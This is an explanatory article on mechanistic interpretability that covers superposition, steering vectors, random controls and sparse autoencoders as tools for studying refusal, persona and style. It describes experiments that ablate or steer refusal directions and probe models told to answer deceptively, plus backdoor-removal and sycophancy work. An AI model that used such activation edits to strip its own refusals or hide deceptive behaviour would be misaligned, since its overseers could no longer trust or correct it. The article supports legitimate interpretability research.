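# Splitting a language model's refusal, persona and style into internal components

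## What is being taken apart

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which an automatic training process sets. Nobody writes the rules by which a model answers one request and refuses another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such rules by recording and altering a model's internal computations and relating them to what the model does. Some divide a trained model into components, meaning any parts small enough to study separately, and try to find which ones make the model refuse a request, take on a character or write in a certain style.

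### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. The embedding is the start of the token's residual stream, the running activation that every layer reads from and adds to. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

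*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a model processes a single token. The word "bank", for example, starts with the same embedding in every sentence. In each layer, attention heads then add context. A head scores the current and earlier tokens for relevance and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the residual stream of "bank", so a nearby "mud" or "fish" shifts its meaning towards rivers and away from money. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. It multiplies the residual stream out into a longer list of numbers, passes each entry through a function that suppresses low values, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the MLP's neurons. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,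 2021), a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions.

Heads and MLPs both add their output to what is already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the residual stream after layer *L* is therefore a plain sum:

*h*(*L*) = embedding + the attention outputs of layers 1 to *L* + the MLP outputs of layers 1 to *L*

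After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Attention lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and many experiments on refusal take their measurements there.

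Because the layers communicate by addition, researchers can ask how much each head or MLP contributed to a result. The residual stream has no natural axes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating it, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect the 17th of Gaperon's 4,096 numbers to mean anything. A direction, which is a vector in the space of activations, may carry meaning, and researchers measure the corresponding property by how far an activation extends along it. Neurons, by contrast, are natural units because the suppressing function acts on each of them separately.

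### From base model to assistant

Language models are usually trained in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned to continue all kinds of text and is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses, often with an added round of training based on human ratings. This produces the assistant people use in a chat window, which has a default character and declines certain requests. Developers often include "Instruct" or "IT" in the names of these models.

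Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and instruction tuning is one kind. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture. A base model and the models fine-tuned from it therefore have the same number of layers and the same residual stream width, so researchers can compare them part by part. Because the weights change, a finding about refusal applies to a particular model at a particular stage of training.

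### More concepts than dimensions

A model that can write about nearly everything has to distinguish far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by giving concepts directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When every concept was always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was rarely active, the network stored additional concepts in overlapping directions, which caused some errors.

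*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which three concepts share two dimensions. The concepts are represented by three arrows, A, B and C, which have length 1 and point out from the centre, 120 degrees apart. If only A is active, with strength 1, a reading along A gives 1 and readings along B and C give −½. A function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the two false readings, so the three concepts fit perfectly as long as only one is active at a time. If A and B are active together, readings along A and B each give ½ instead of 1. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel out, and no method of reading can distinguish this case from one in which nothing is active. This interference causes little error if concepts are seldom active together. Under that condition, in the mathematical setting of *How Many Features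 Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of concepts that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Suppose the sheet's horizontal and vertical axes are two neurons, and A lies along the horizontal. The horizontal neuron's activation rises with A and falls with B and C, while the vertical neuron's rises with B and falls with C. Each neuron responds to more than one concept, so using neurons as the parts would give mixtures of concepts. Anyone looking for the three arrows has to find them among infinitely many directions, without knowing how many arrows there are or where they point. Two extraction methods can return different parts from the same activations, and both results can look reasonable.

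Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Neurons that respond to several concepts do not prove it. In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two concepts are stored at right angles and the pair is turned by 45 degrees, so both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts' directions do not overlap. Overlap, where it does occur, is not always a result of packing many concepts into limited space. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that directions align when their concepts are related in meaning. A direction for refusing and a direction for sounding stern could overlap for either reason.

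Researchers have responded by working with four kinds of part:

- A direction is a vector in activation space, which researchers often compute as a difference in means: the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it.
- A learned feature is one entry in a large dictionary of directions, which a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns by rebuilding each activation from a few entries.
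- Neurons and attention heads are the units that the architecture itself supplies, so they need no extraction.
- A piece of the weights, or parameter subcomponent, is a very simple (rank-one) matrix, and the pieces together sum to one of the model's own weight matrices.

### Refusal, persona and style

Researchers need a way to measure refusal, persona and style before they can look for their components. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the request asks. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) measured refusal in two ways. They used a separate classifier to label complete responses, and for a quicker measurement they calculated the log-odds of refusal from the model's predictions at the end of the prompt. Persona is the character that a model displays across its responses. Researchers break it down into traits such as sycophancy, the tendency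 to flatter and agree, and usually have a second language model score each response against a fixed description of the trait. Style is how a model says something, as distinct from what it says or decides. Researchers can often measure it by counting, for instance, the number of words of a certain class per 100 tokens.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed, and the model replies, "What a clever question! Regrettably, I am unable to assist with entering premises that belong to another person." This reply is a refusal because it gives no method. It also flatters the user, which is a mark of a sycophantic persona, and its style is formal, with "regrettably" and "premises" instead of "sorry" and "shed". The model could refuse without the compliment or the formality by saying, "Nope, can't help you break into a shed." It could also keep both and comply, as in "What a clever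 question! Regrettably, one must first remove the hinges."

Refusal, persona and style rarely vary one at a time in real collections of responses. If the refusals in a data set are formal and the helpful answers are chatty, the difference between their averages contains formality as well as refusal, and a researcher may label all of it "refusal". Formality is then a confound, meaning that it varies together with refusal and could explain the result instead. Measurements can have the same problem, since a refusal detector that searches for "unable to assist" partly detects style.

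*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows that the wording of a refusal can change while the decision to refuse stays the same. The experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and prompts about the model itself that it already refused. The model was steered by adding a direction to its activations as it ran, and this direction came from the contrast between harmful and normal prompts. At the strongest reported setting, content-safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The model kept refusing throughout. The experiment did not test whether the decision can change while the wording stays the same.

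Persona and style are harder to separate, since a model expresses its persona almost entirely through words. The most workable test is to rewrite a response in a different style and see what remains. If an editor removes every compliment from a sycophantic model's response, it will still endorse the user's mistaken claim, so the endorsement belongs to the persona.

### Readable, controlling, used

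A paper that reports a component "for" refusal may be making any of three claims. The component may be readable, meaning that its activation predicts refusal. It may control refusal, meaning that altering it changes the behaviour. Or the unaltered model may use it to produce refusals on ordinary inputs. Each claim needs its own evidence, but studies often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

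Reading is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, on activations and check its predictions on new examples, ideally with confounds such as topic and length held equal. Accurate predictions show that the information is present, but a probe can also fail when the information is there. Shi and colleagues describe two rare concepts that share one dimension, one in the positive direction and the other in the negative. The best linear probe recovers only half the variance of each, while a probe that sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of it.

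Showing that a component controls a behaviour requires an intervention. Researchers steer with the component or ablate it (remove it or its contribution), measure the behaviour, and repeat the test with a random component of equal size as a control. They also have to check that the output still makes sense, because a damaged model stops refusing too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that align with a truth probe are also the ones that change a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split its activations into SAE features. They then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending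 on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The shared features' lead is not very surprising, since they were selected partly for the answer's sensitivity to them, and it shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Even so, alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features change the answer.

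Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that transplanting some middle-layer activations from one image to another changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

Even careful authors still mistake evidence that a feature can control a model's output for evidence that the model normally uses that feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits". But ordinary text never activates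 the feature that strongly, so the experiment shows that the feature can change the model's output without showing whether the unaltered model relies on it.

Steering can push a model's activations far outside their normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical change in activation between a prompt that set up the task properly and a scrambled version of it. When scaled down to that typical length, they had very little effect. The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so the result doesn't show how common the pattern is.

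In another experiment from the same paper, the model does compute from the edited value. The researchers fine-tuned models to keep a written record of their position in a puzzle, then altered the internal representation of one recorded position without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the next step followed from the altered position in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers swapped the upcoming move, the answer changed to match. Refusal and persona can't be tested this precisely because there is no known rule for what should happen next.

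Researchers can instead measure how much of a natural difference in behaviour passes through the component. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got very different results for refusal and sycophancy. For refusal, they first disabled a set of internal connections, which lowered the log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored only the activation's extent along the refusal direction, a single number per prompt token, and recovered 94.2% of the drop. For sycophancy, steering worked well, cutting the judge's score from 80.2 to 38.7. But when they took a run with a sycophantic instruction and replaced only the activation's extent along the sycophancy direction with the value from a matching non-sycophantic run, just 29.7% of the natural shift disappeared. Replacing everything except that direction removed 48.5%.

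The two figures are not strictly comparable. The refusal figure comes from repairing damage that the researchers had caused, measured at the end of the prompt, while the sycophancy figure comes from a difference that the instructions produced. Barez and colleagues also note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

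## Extracting a direction from contrasting examples and testing it

Most published style directions are differences in means, and the same method also produces refusal directions and persona vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common variants. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, which gives the difference in means. Other methods train a probe on each attention head or take the first principal component of the differences, the axis along which they vary most.

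### The procedure

1. Write pairs of examples that differ in the property and in as little else as possible, and keep a separate set of prompts for testing.
2. Run the model on every example and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, the same on both sides. Many studies use the last token.
3. Average each side and subtract: *d* = mean with the property − mean without it.
4. Divide *d* by its length. The result, *r*, has length 1.
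5. To steer, replace each activation *x* with *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength. To project the direction out, replace *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*.
6. Generate responses to the held-out prompts, with and without the intervention, and score them for the property and for general quality.
7. Repeat the intervention with random directions, at the same layer and tokens and with a change of the same size.

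The dot product *x*·*r* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It gives the activation's extent along *r*.

For example, a model whose activations have only three numbers might have a mean activation of (3, 2, 1) on formal texts and (1, 1, −1) on casual ones. The difference is (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so *r* = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). An activation *x* = (3, 0, 3) has an extent of 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 along *r*. Steering with α = 3 moves it to (5, 1, 5), where the extent is 7. Projecting out *r* instead subtracts 4*r*, or (8/3, 4/3, 8/3), from *x* and leaves (1/3, −4/3, 1/3), where the extent is 0.

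The formal mean has an extent of 10/3 and the casual mean 1/3, so an extent of 0 is slightly beyond the casual mean rather than neutral. Projecting out "formality" sets the extent to 0, so a researcher who does this and gets casual text may simply have steered towards casual text. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) avoids this by removing only the deviation from an average activation μ, with the formula *x* − ((*x* − μ)·*r*)*r*. If μ is the midpoint of the two means, the result has an extent of 11/6.

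### When every formal example is a legal text

Suppose all the formal examples are legal texts and the casual ones are everyday chat. The difference in means then includes the difference in topic as well as the difference in formality. If topic contributes (2, 0, 0) and formality contributes (0, 1, 2), the sum is still (2, 1, 2), and the two parts can't be recovered from it. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here the cosine between *r* and the topic axis is 2/3, so steering for formality also pushes the model towards legal topics. Testing on held-out examples from the same collection won't detect the error, because their formal texts are legal too.

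If the researcher knows the topic direction, projecting it out of (2, 1, 2) leaves (0, 1, 2), the part due to formality. But the topic direction must come from examples with the same formality, such as casual talk about contracts and casual talk about football. Otherwise it will contain some formality, and projecting it out will also remove part of the formality direction. Writing each text in both registers makes this step unnecessary, because every topic then appears equally often on both sides and cancels out. A stricter contrast keeps the response text identical and changes only the instruction before it.

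In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a confound harms steering. For ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, they built two example sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic group. They computed each concept's direction as its mean activation minus the average of all the concept means. With the skewed examples, the cosine similarity between the concept direction and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, out of a maximum of 2. Projecting out the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

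The same paper proposes a remedy that needs no topic labels. It keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along directions in which the target's examples vary more than those of other concepts. This method scored 0.543 on the skewed set, but it depends on the other concepts' examples varying in topic. If legal language occurs only in the formal examples, the method is unlikely to filter it out.

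### Wording, token position and sample size

The form of the prompt changes the extracted direction even when the topic stays the same. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) extracted directions for 36 behaviours from Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven kinds of prompt. Some included an instruction or worked examples, and some included the answer. Directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Much of this variation comes from the token position at which Braun recorded the activation. When the prompt included the answer, he recorded at the answer token, where the model predicts the text that follows the answer. Otherwise, he recorded at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer itself.

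The seven kinds of prompt had similar average effects, but steering pushed 29 to 43% of test samples the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3 to 50%. Reporting only the mean shift can therefore make a direction look effective even when it backfires on a third of inputs.

Braun also found a way to spot likely failures without steering the model. Behaviours were easier to steer when the differences from individual pairs pointed in roughly the same direction as their average, and when the two sets of activations overlapped little along that direction. If the differences point in widely varying directions, one direction probably doesn't describe the behaviour well.

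Small samples give unreliable directions because activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers, each varying independently from example to example with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 50 examples on each side. Even if the two groups do not truly differ, the difference in their means will have a length of about √(2 × 4096 / 50), or 12.8, by chance. The training examples will appear to be separated by nearly 13 standard deviations along this direction, but new examples will show no separation. If there is a true difference of length 10, the extracted direction will have a cosine of only about 0.62 with it. With 500 examples on each side, the cosine rises to about 0.93.

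Real activations are neither independent nor equally variable, so researchers have to check how many pairs their own direction needs before it stabilises. Braun drew random subsets from 500 pairs and compared each subset's direction with the one from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures slightly overstate the stability because each subset's pairs are also in the full set.

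A stable direction may still be the wrong one. When prompts contained an explicit instruction and no written answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most behaviours, yet these directions steered no more reliably than the rest. A set in which every formal example is a legal text would also give a stable direction, but that direction could represent legal content rather than formality.

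### Scoring the outputs

The simplest scorer for formality counts words such as "regrettably" and "hereby" and checks for contractions. It is easy to run and repeatable, but a model that just repeats "hereby" will score highly. Srivastav's experiments on output language show how far a count can diverge from quality. He extracted a direction that separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, and steered the model towards Chinese while it answered 200 school-level science questions.

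| Condition | Responses with reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering did best of the four on the amount of Chinese but produced no usable answers. Moderate steering lost accuracy largely because some answers were malformed, since 92.5% of the valid ones were correct.

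Steering can make a model's writing worse, so studies set a minimum standard of quality. Xenos and colleagues counted a result on their emotion and personality tests only if fluency and relevance to the prompt were both above 85%. The quality test also has to resemble the intended use. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

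A second language model acting as judge can recognise formal writing that contains none of the expected words and detect when a text stops making sense, but its errors are harder to predict. It may give higher scores to longer responses or to whichever response comes first. Srivastav did not tell the judge which response was steered, put the two in random order and repeated 83 comparisons with the order reversed. An automatic similarity score had a rank correlation of only 0.666 with the judge's ratings of preserved meaning, partly because two texts can be similar overall and still differ on an important fact. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people score 296 outputs, and their scores ranked the steering methods in the same order as the judge's.

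A score also needs a baseline for comparison. On AxBench, the Gemma-2-9B model that Xenos and colleagues used scored 0.17 without steering, 0.48 with an ordinary difference in means and 0.84 with their improved method. A short instruction in the prompt scored 1.03. Steering clearly had an effect, but prompting worked better if the only goal was to produce the behaviour.

### What a random control can show

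Adding any sufficiently large vector to a model's activations will change what it writes. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the change comes from size alone. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and *r* is typically about 1/64, so adding a random vector hardly moves the activation along *r*.

In Srivastav's clearest case, steering along the language direction made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal size. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a smaller but still distinct effect for a style direction, the use of analogies. Random vectors left the overall score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. To check that the vector was not just simplifying the text, the researchers also applied it to creative-writing prompts. The responses became longer and used more analogies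 but remained fluent.

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors is fair only if they have the same length. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses two kinds of random control. In one, the random vectors always have length 1, so a longer steering vector can score higher because of its length alone. In the other, the random vectors are as long as the steering vector. With lengths matched, steering towards the language of a set of maths problems gave a score of 65.87, against 62.43 for random vectors. The language vectors scored higher in 10 of 12 languages, but most of that performance did not depend on having the right direction.

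Pushes in random directions can also favour one outcome. Srivastav found that they made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English. They could also reduce refusal, since damaging a model can be enough to stop it refusing. It is therefore better to test several random directions than one, and to report the full range of their effects next to the result.

The random directions should also get the same search for a good layer and strength. A researcher who tries the real direction at 30 layers and ten strengths, then tests one random vector at the best setting, has given the real direction 300 chances to succeed and the random vector only one. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that even random directions can steer models effectively when the strength is learned and varies with the context, although they rarely succeeded at a fixed strength.

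Comparison with random directions sometimes rules out a promising result. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They used a direction built from questions that earlier researchers had used to detect such behaviour, but this direction worked no better than random ones.

### Can steering identify a unique direction?

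More than one direction can pass all these tests. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering results can never identify a single direction. Their proof assumes that, for small changes, the layers after the steered one behave almost linearly. Adding α*v* to an activation then changes the output scores by approximately α*Jv*. The Jacobian matrix *J* describes how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation.

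Suppose some vector *n* has no effect on the output, so that *Jn* = 0. The set of all such vectors is the null space of *J*. Then *J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv* + *Jn* = *Jv*, so steering with *v* + *n* gives the same output as steering with *v*. The same is true for any multiple of *n*, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to *v*. In the formality example, if the later layers were unaffected by the second number, (2, 1, 2) and (2, −8, 2) would have identical effects even though they are at right angles.

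The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. *J* has one row per vocabulary token and one column per number in the activation. Vocabularies are much larger than activations, so the shape of *J* does not guarantee a null space. The paper relies on evidence that *J* has low effective rank, which means that many directions have weak effects, not that they have none. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if *n* lies in the null space of every prompt's *J*, and the proof does not establish that such a vector exists.

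Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space's size by recording activations on 200 prompts and counting the directions in which they varied appreciably, between 57 and 139 depending on the model and layer. They treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But a direction in which activations did not vary during the recording may still strongly affect the output when someone pushes activations along it, so the count does not establish the null space's size. The authors acknowledge that they did not verify the link to *J*. Their percentages are also wrong. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a rank of 57, their formula gives a null space of 98.6%, not the reported 94.3%. All six reported figures match dividing the rank by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

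#### Random perturbations are not in the null space

The main experiment tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, the researchers computed a difference in means *v* from 50 pairs. They steered with *v* alone and with *v* plus a random vector at right angles to it, then scored the outputs with automatic classifiers. The two sets of scores differed little. With ten random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's *d* (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation) was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. The researchers treat anything below 0.2 as equivalent.

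The random vectors are not in the null space, since the paper's appendix shows that adding them changes the model's raw output scores. For formality in Qwen, steering with *v* moved the next-token scores a distance of 43.7 from the unsteered model, and adding a random vector of the same length as *v* moved them another 40.9. Across all ten combinations of trait and model, adding the random vector moved the scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did.

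In Qwen, adding a random vector to *v* typically changes the scores only about 0.71 times as much as replacing *v* with one. The paper presents this ratio as reassuring, but it could arise simply because replacement removes one vector and inserts another. If the two have unrelated effects of equal size, the combined change is √2 times as large as either alone, and 1/√2 is about 0.71. Llama's lower ratios fit the same explanation. For formality, removing a shift of 119 and adding an unrelated one of 64 should give a distance of √(119² + 64²), or about 135, and the measured distance was 137.

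The simpler interpretation is that random directions change the output considerably but have little effect on any particular trait. Every random control depends on that fact. It does not show that *v* and the altered vector are interchangeable inside the model.

#### The vectors with cosine −0.54

In the paper, steering with *v* and steering with the first principal component of the activations gave similar scores, even though the two vectors were not closely aligned. For sentiment in Llama, their cosine was −0.54, but the scores differed by a Cohen's *d* of only 0.19. Across all traits and both models, the cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and no difference in scores exceeded a *d* of 0.27.

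The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because if *u* is a valid answer, so is −*u*. Reversing the sign of this component changes the cosine from −0.54 to 0.54, a moderate similarity. Srivastav fixed the sign of his component so that the positive end meant the target language, and Xenos and colleagues aligned the sign of one of their baseline directions with the difference in means. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't give a rule for choosing the sign.

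The sign also matters for behaviour. If *v* makes text more positive, a vector that points partly the opposite way should make it more negative, unless the rest of that vector compensates. The two vectors would also score about the same if neither had much effect on sentiment, and ruling this out requires the score without steering. A difference of 0.19 between two vectors is small if each shifts sentiment by 2.0, but if each shifts it by only 0.2, the difference is almost as large as the effect and the comparison is meaningless. The authors state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot scores for strengths from 0 to 3, but they do not tabulate trait scores with and without steering.

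Another result in the paper is evidence against equivalence. When the authors tested different sets of prompts, the original and altered vectors differed on the ordinary prompts by a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores, but Cohen's *d* divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance should make it smaller.

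A more decisive version of the experiment would measure five conditions on the same prompts: no steering, *v*, −*v*, the random vector alone, and *v* combined with the random vector. If *v* raises the trait, −*v* lowers it and the random vector does neither, the combined result can be interpreted clearly.

#### Other evidence that directions are not unique

Other work gives better evidence for the narrower claim that quite different vectors can steer about equally well. Braun's seven kinds of prompt are one example. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted trait vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narration. The vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5, but those from all three sources had some steering effect on average. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors at every layer to reproduce the activations that a prompt produces. Different training methods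 produced dissimilar vectors, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched the prompt's.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. A vector's effect at one strength therefore may not indicate its effect at another, although these vectors were optimised to behave this way and do not show that an ordinary difference in means would. The results also limit the null-space proof, which assumes that effects scale and add.

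The fact that several vectors work hardly matters for practical control. But researchers who want to claim that their vector is *the* representation of formality in the model should at least extract the direction again from different prompts first and compare the results.

### Truth directions and an assigned persona

A direction can also track a behaviour closely without producing it. Ghosh tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (November 2026), using Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. Ghosh told each model to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, then asked about falsehoods that people believed at the time. The models called 41 to 89% of them true, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. The truth probes, which were trained to tell true statements from false ones, also shifted towards "true".

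Little of the persona's effect on the answer seems to come from changing what the model represents as true. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the effect fell by only 0 to 13%. If the persona raised agreement from 5 to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. Readings from a probe at the position where the model gives its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

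Most of the effect must therefore reach the answer by a route other than these directions. The experiment does not identify that route, and Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. The tests used only linear probes, so the model may still use a representation of truth that such probes cannot capture.

The choice of statements matters here as much as it does for formality, because beliefs from 1500 differ from modern ones in topic and vocabulary, and a probe might respond to either. *When role playing do models believe what they say* describes a control that compares two sets of statements on the same topics, all false by present-day knowledge, which differ only in whether the persona would have believed them. If the probe's output rises only for the believed set, the probe is tracking the persona's beliefs rather than the subject matter.

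## Learning a dictionary of sparse features

A difference in means gives a direction for a property the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features from ordinary activations, without labelled examples. It can find properties nobody thought to look for, but researchers then have to work out what each feature represents.

### From activation to sparse code and back

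For an activation *x*, recorded at one layer for one token, the SAE works in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one number per feature.
2. A function sets most of these numbers to zero. The resulting list, *z*, is the sparse code, and its non-zero entries are the features active on that token.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *d* by its number in the code and adds up the results, along with another constant vector: *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

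Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss, which in the standard version is:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the code towards zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1 or include the lengths in the penalty. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the code tiny and the directions very long.

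The penalty shrinks the feature strengths in the code, as the overlapping arrows A, B and C from the superposition example show. If the activation is 2A, setting negative readings to zero leaves the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly 2A. But with the penalty, the loss for a code of (*a*, 0, 0) is (2 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength in the code is 1.9 instead of 2. A feature with a true strength below λ/2 disappears from the code.

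Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their size. TopK keeps the *k* highest numbers for each token. BatchTopK keeps the highest numbers across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

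In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on activations from Gemma-2-2B, each of which has 2,304 numbers. To label a sample of the features, they showed a language model up to 15 of the text passages that activated each feature most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". A second model then received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score, and guessing would give 0.5. The score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects Gemma's output.

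### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary might contain one feature for legal language, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate features for contracts, statutes and court judgments, a pattern called feature splitting. Each narrower feature can have an accurate label, but a researcher who ablates only the contract feature may wrongly conclude that legal language has little effect on the model.

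In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs where it applies, because a more specific feature represents it there. Suppose formality and the word "hereby" have perpendicular directions *F* and *H* of length 1, and the activation on "hereby" is *F* + *H*. Representing it with two separate features adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. A single feature halfway between them, with strength √2, reconstructs the same activation and adds only about 1.41λ. Training can therefore produce a "hereby" feature that also carries formality, while the formality feature stays inactive on that word. In a TopK SAE, merging the two features frees one of the *k* places.

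The formality feature would still look convincing on its top examples. But as a detector it would miss "hereby", one of the most formal words in English, and ablating it would not remove that word's formality. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the model's features into several.

### Crosscoders and features that only seem new

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. The encoder takes both models' activations on the same text and produces a single code. Each feature has two decoder directions, one to reconstruct each model's activations. If a feature's base direction has almost zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, and earlier studies interpreted such features as concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

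Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways the sparsity penalty produces this pattern for features that both models share. One is complete shrinkage, an extreme case of the shrinkage described above. If a feature contributes only weakly to the base model, the penalty can reduce its base direction to zero, which leaves that contribution in the reconstruction error.

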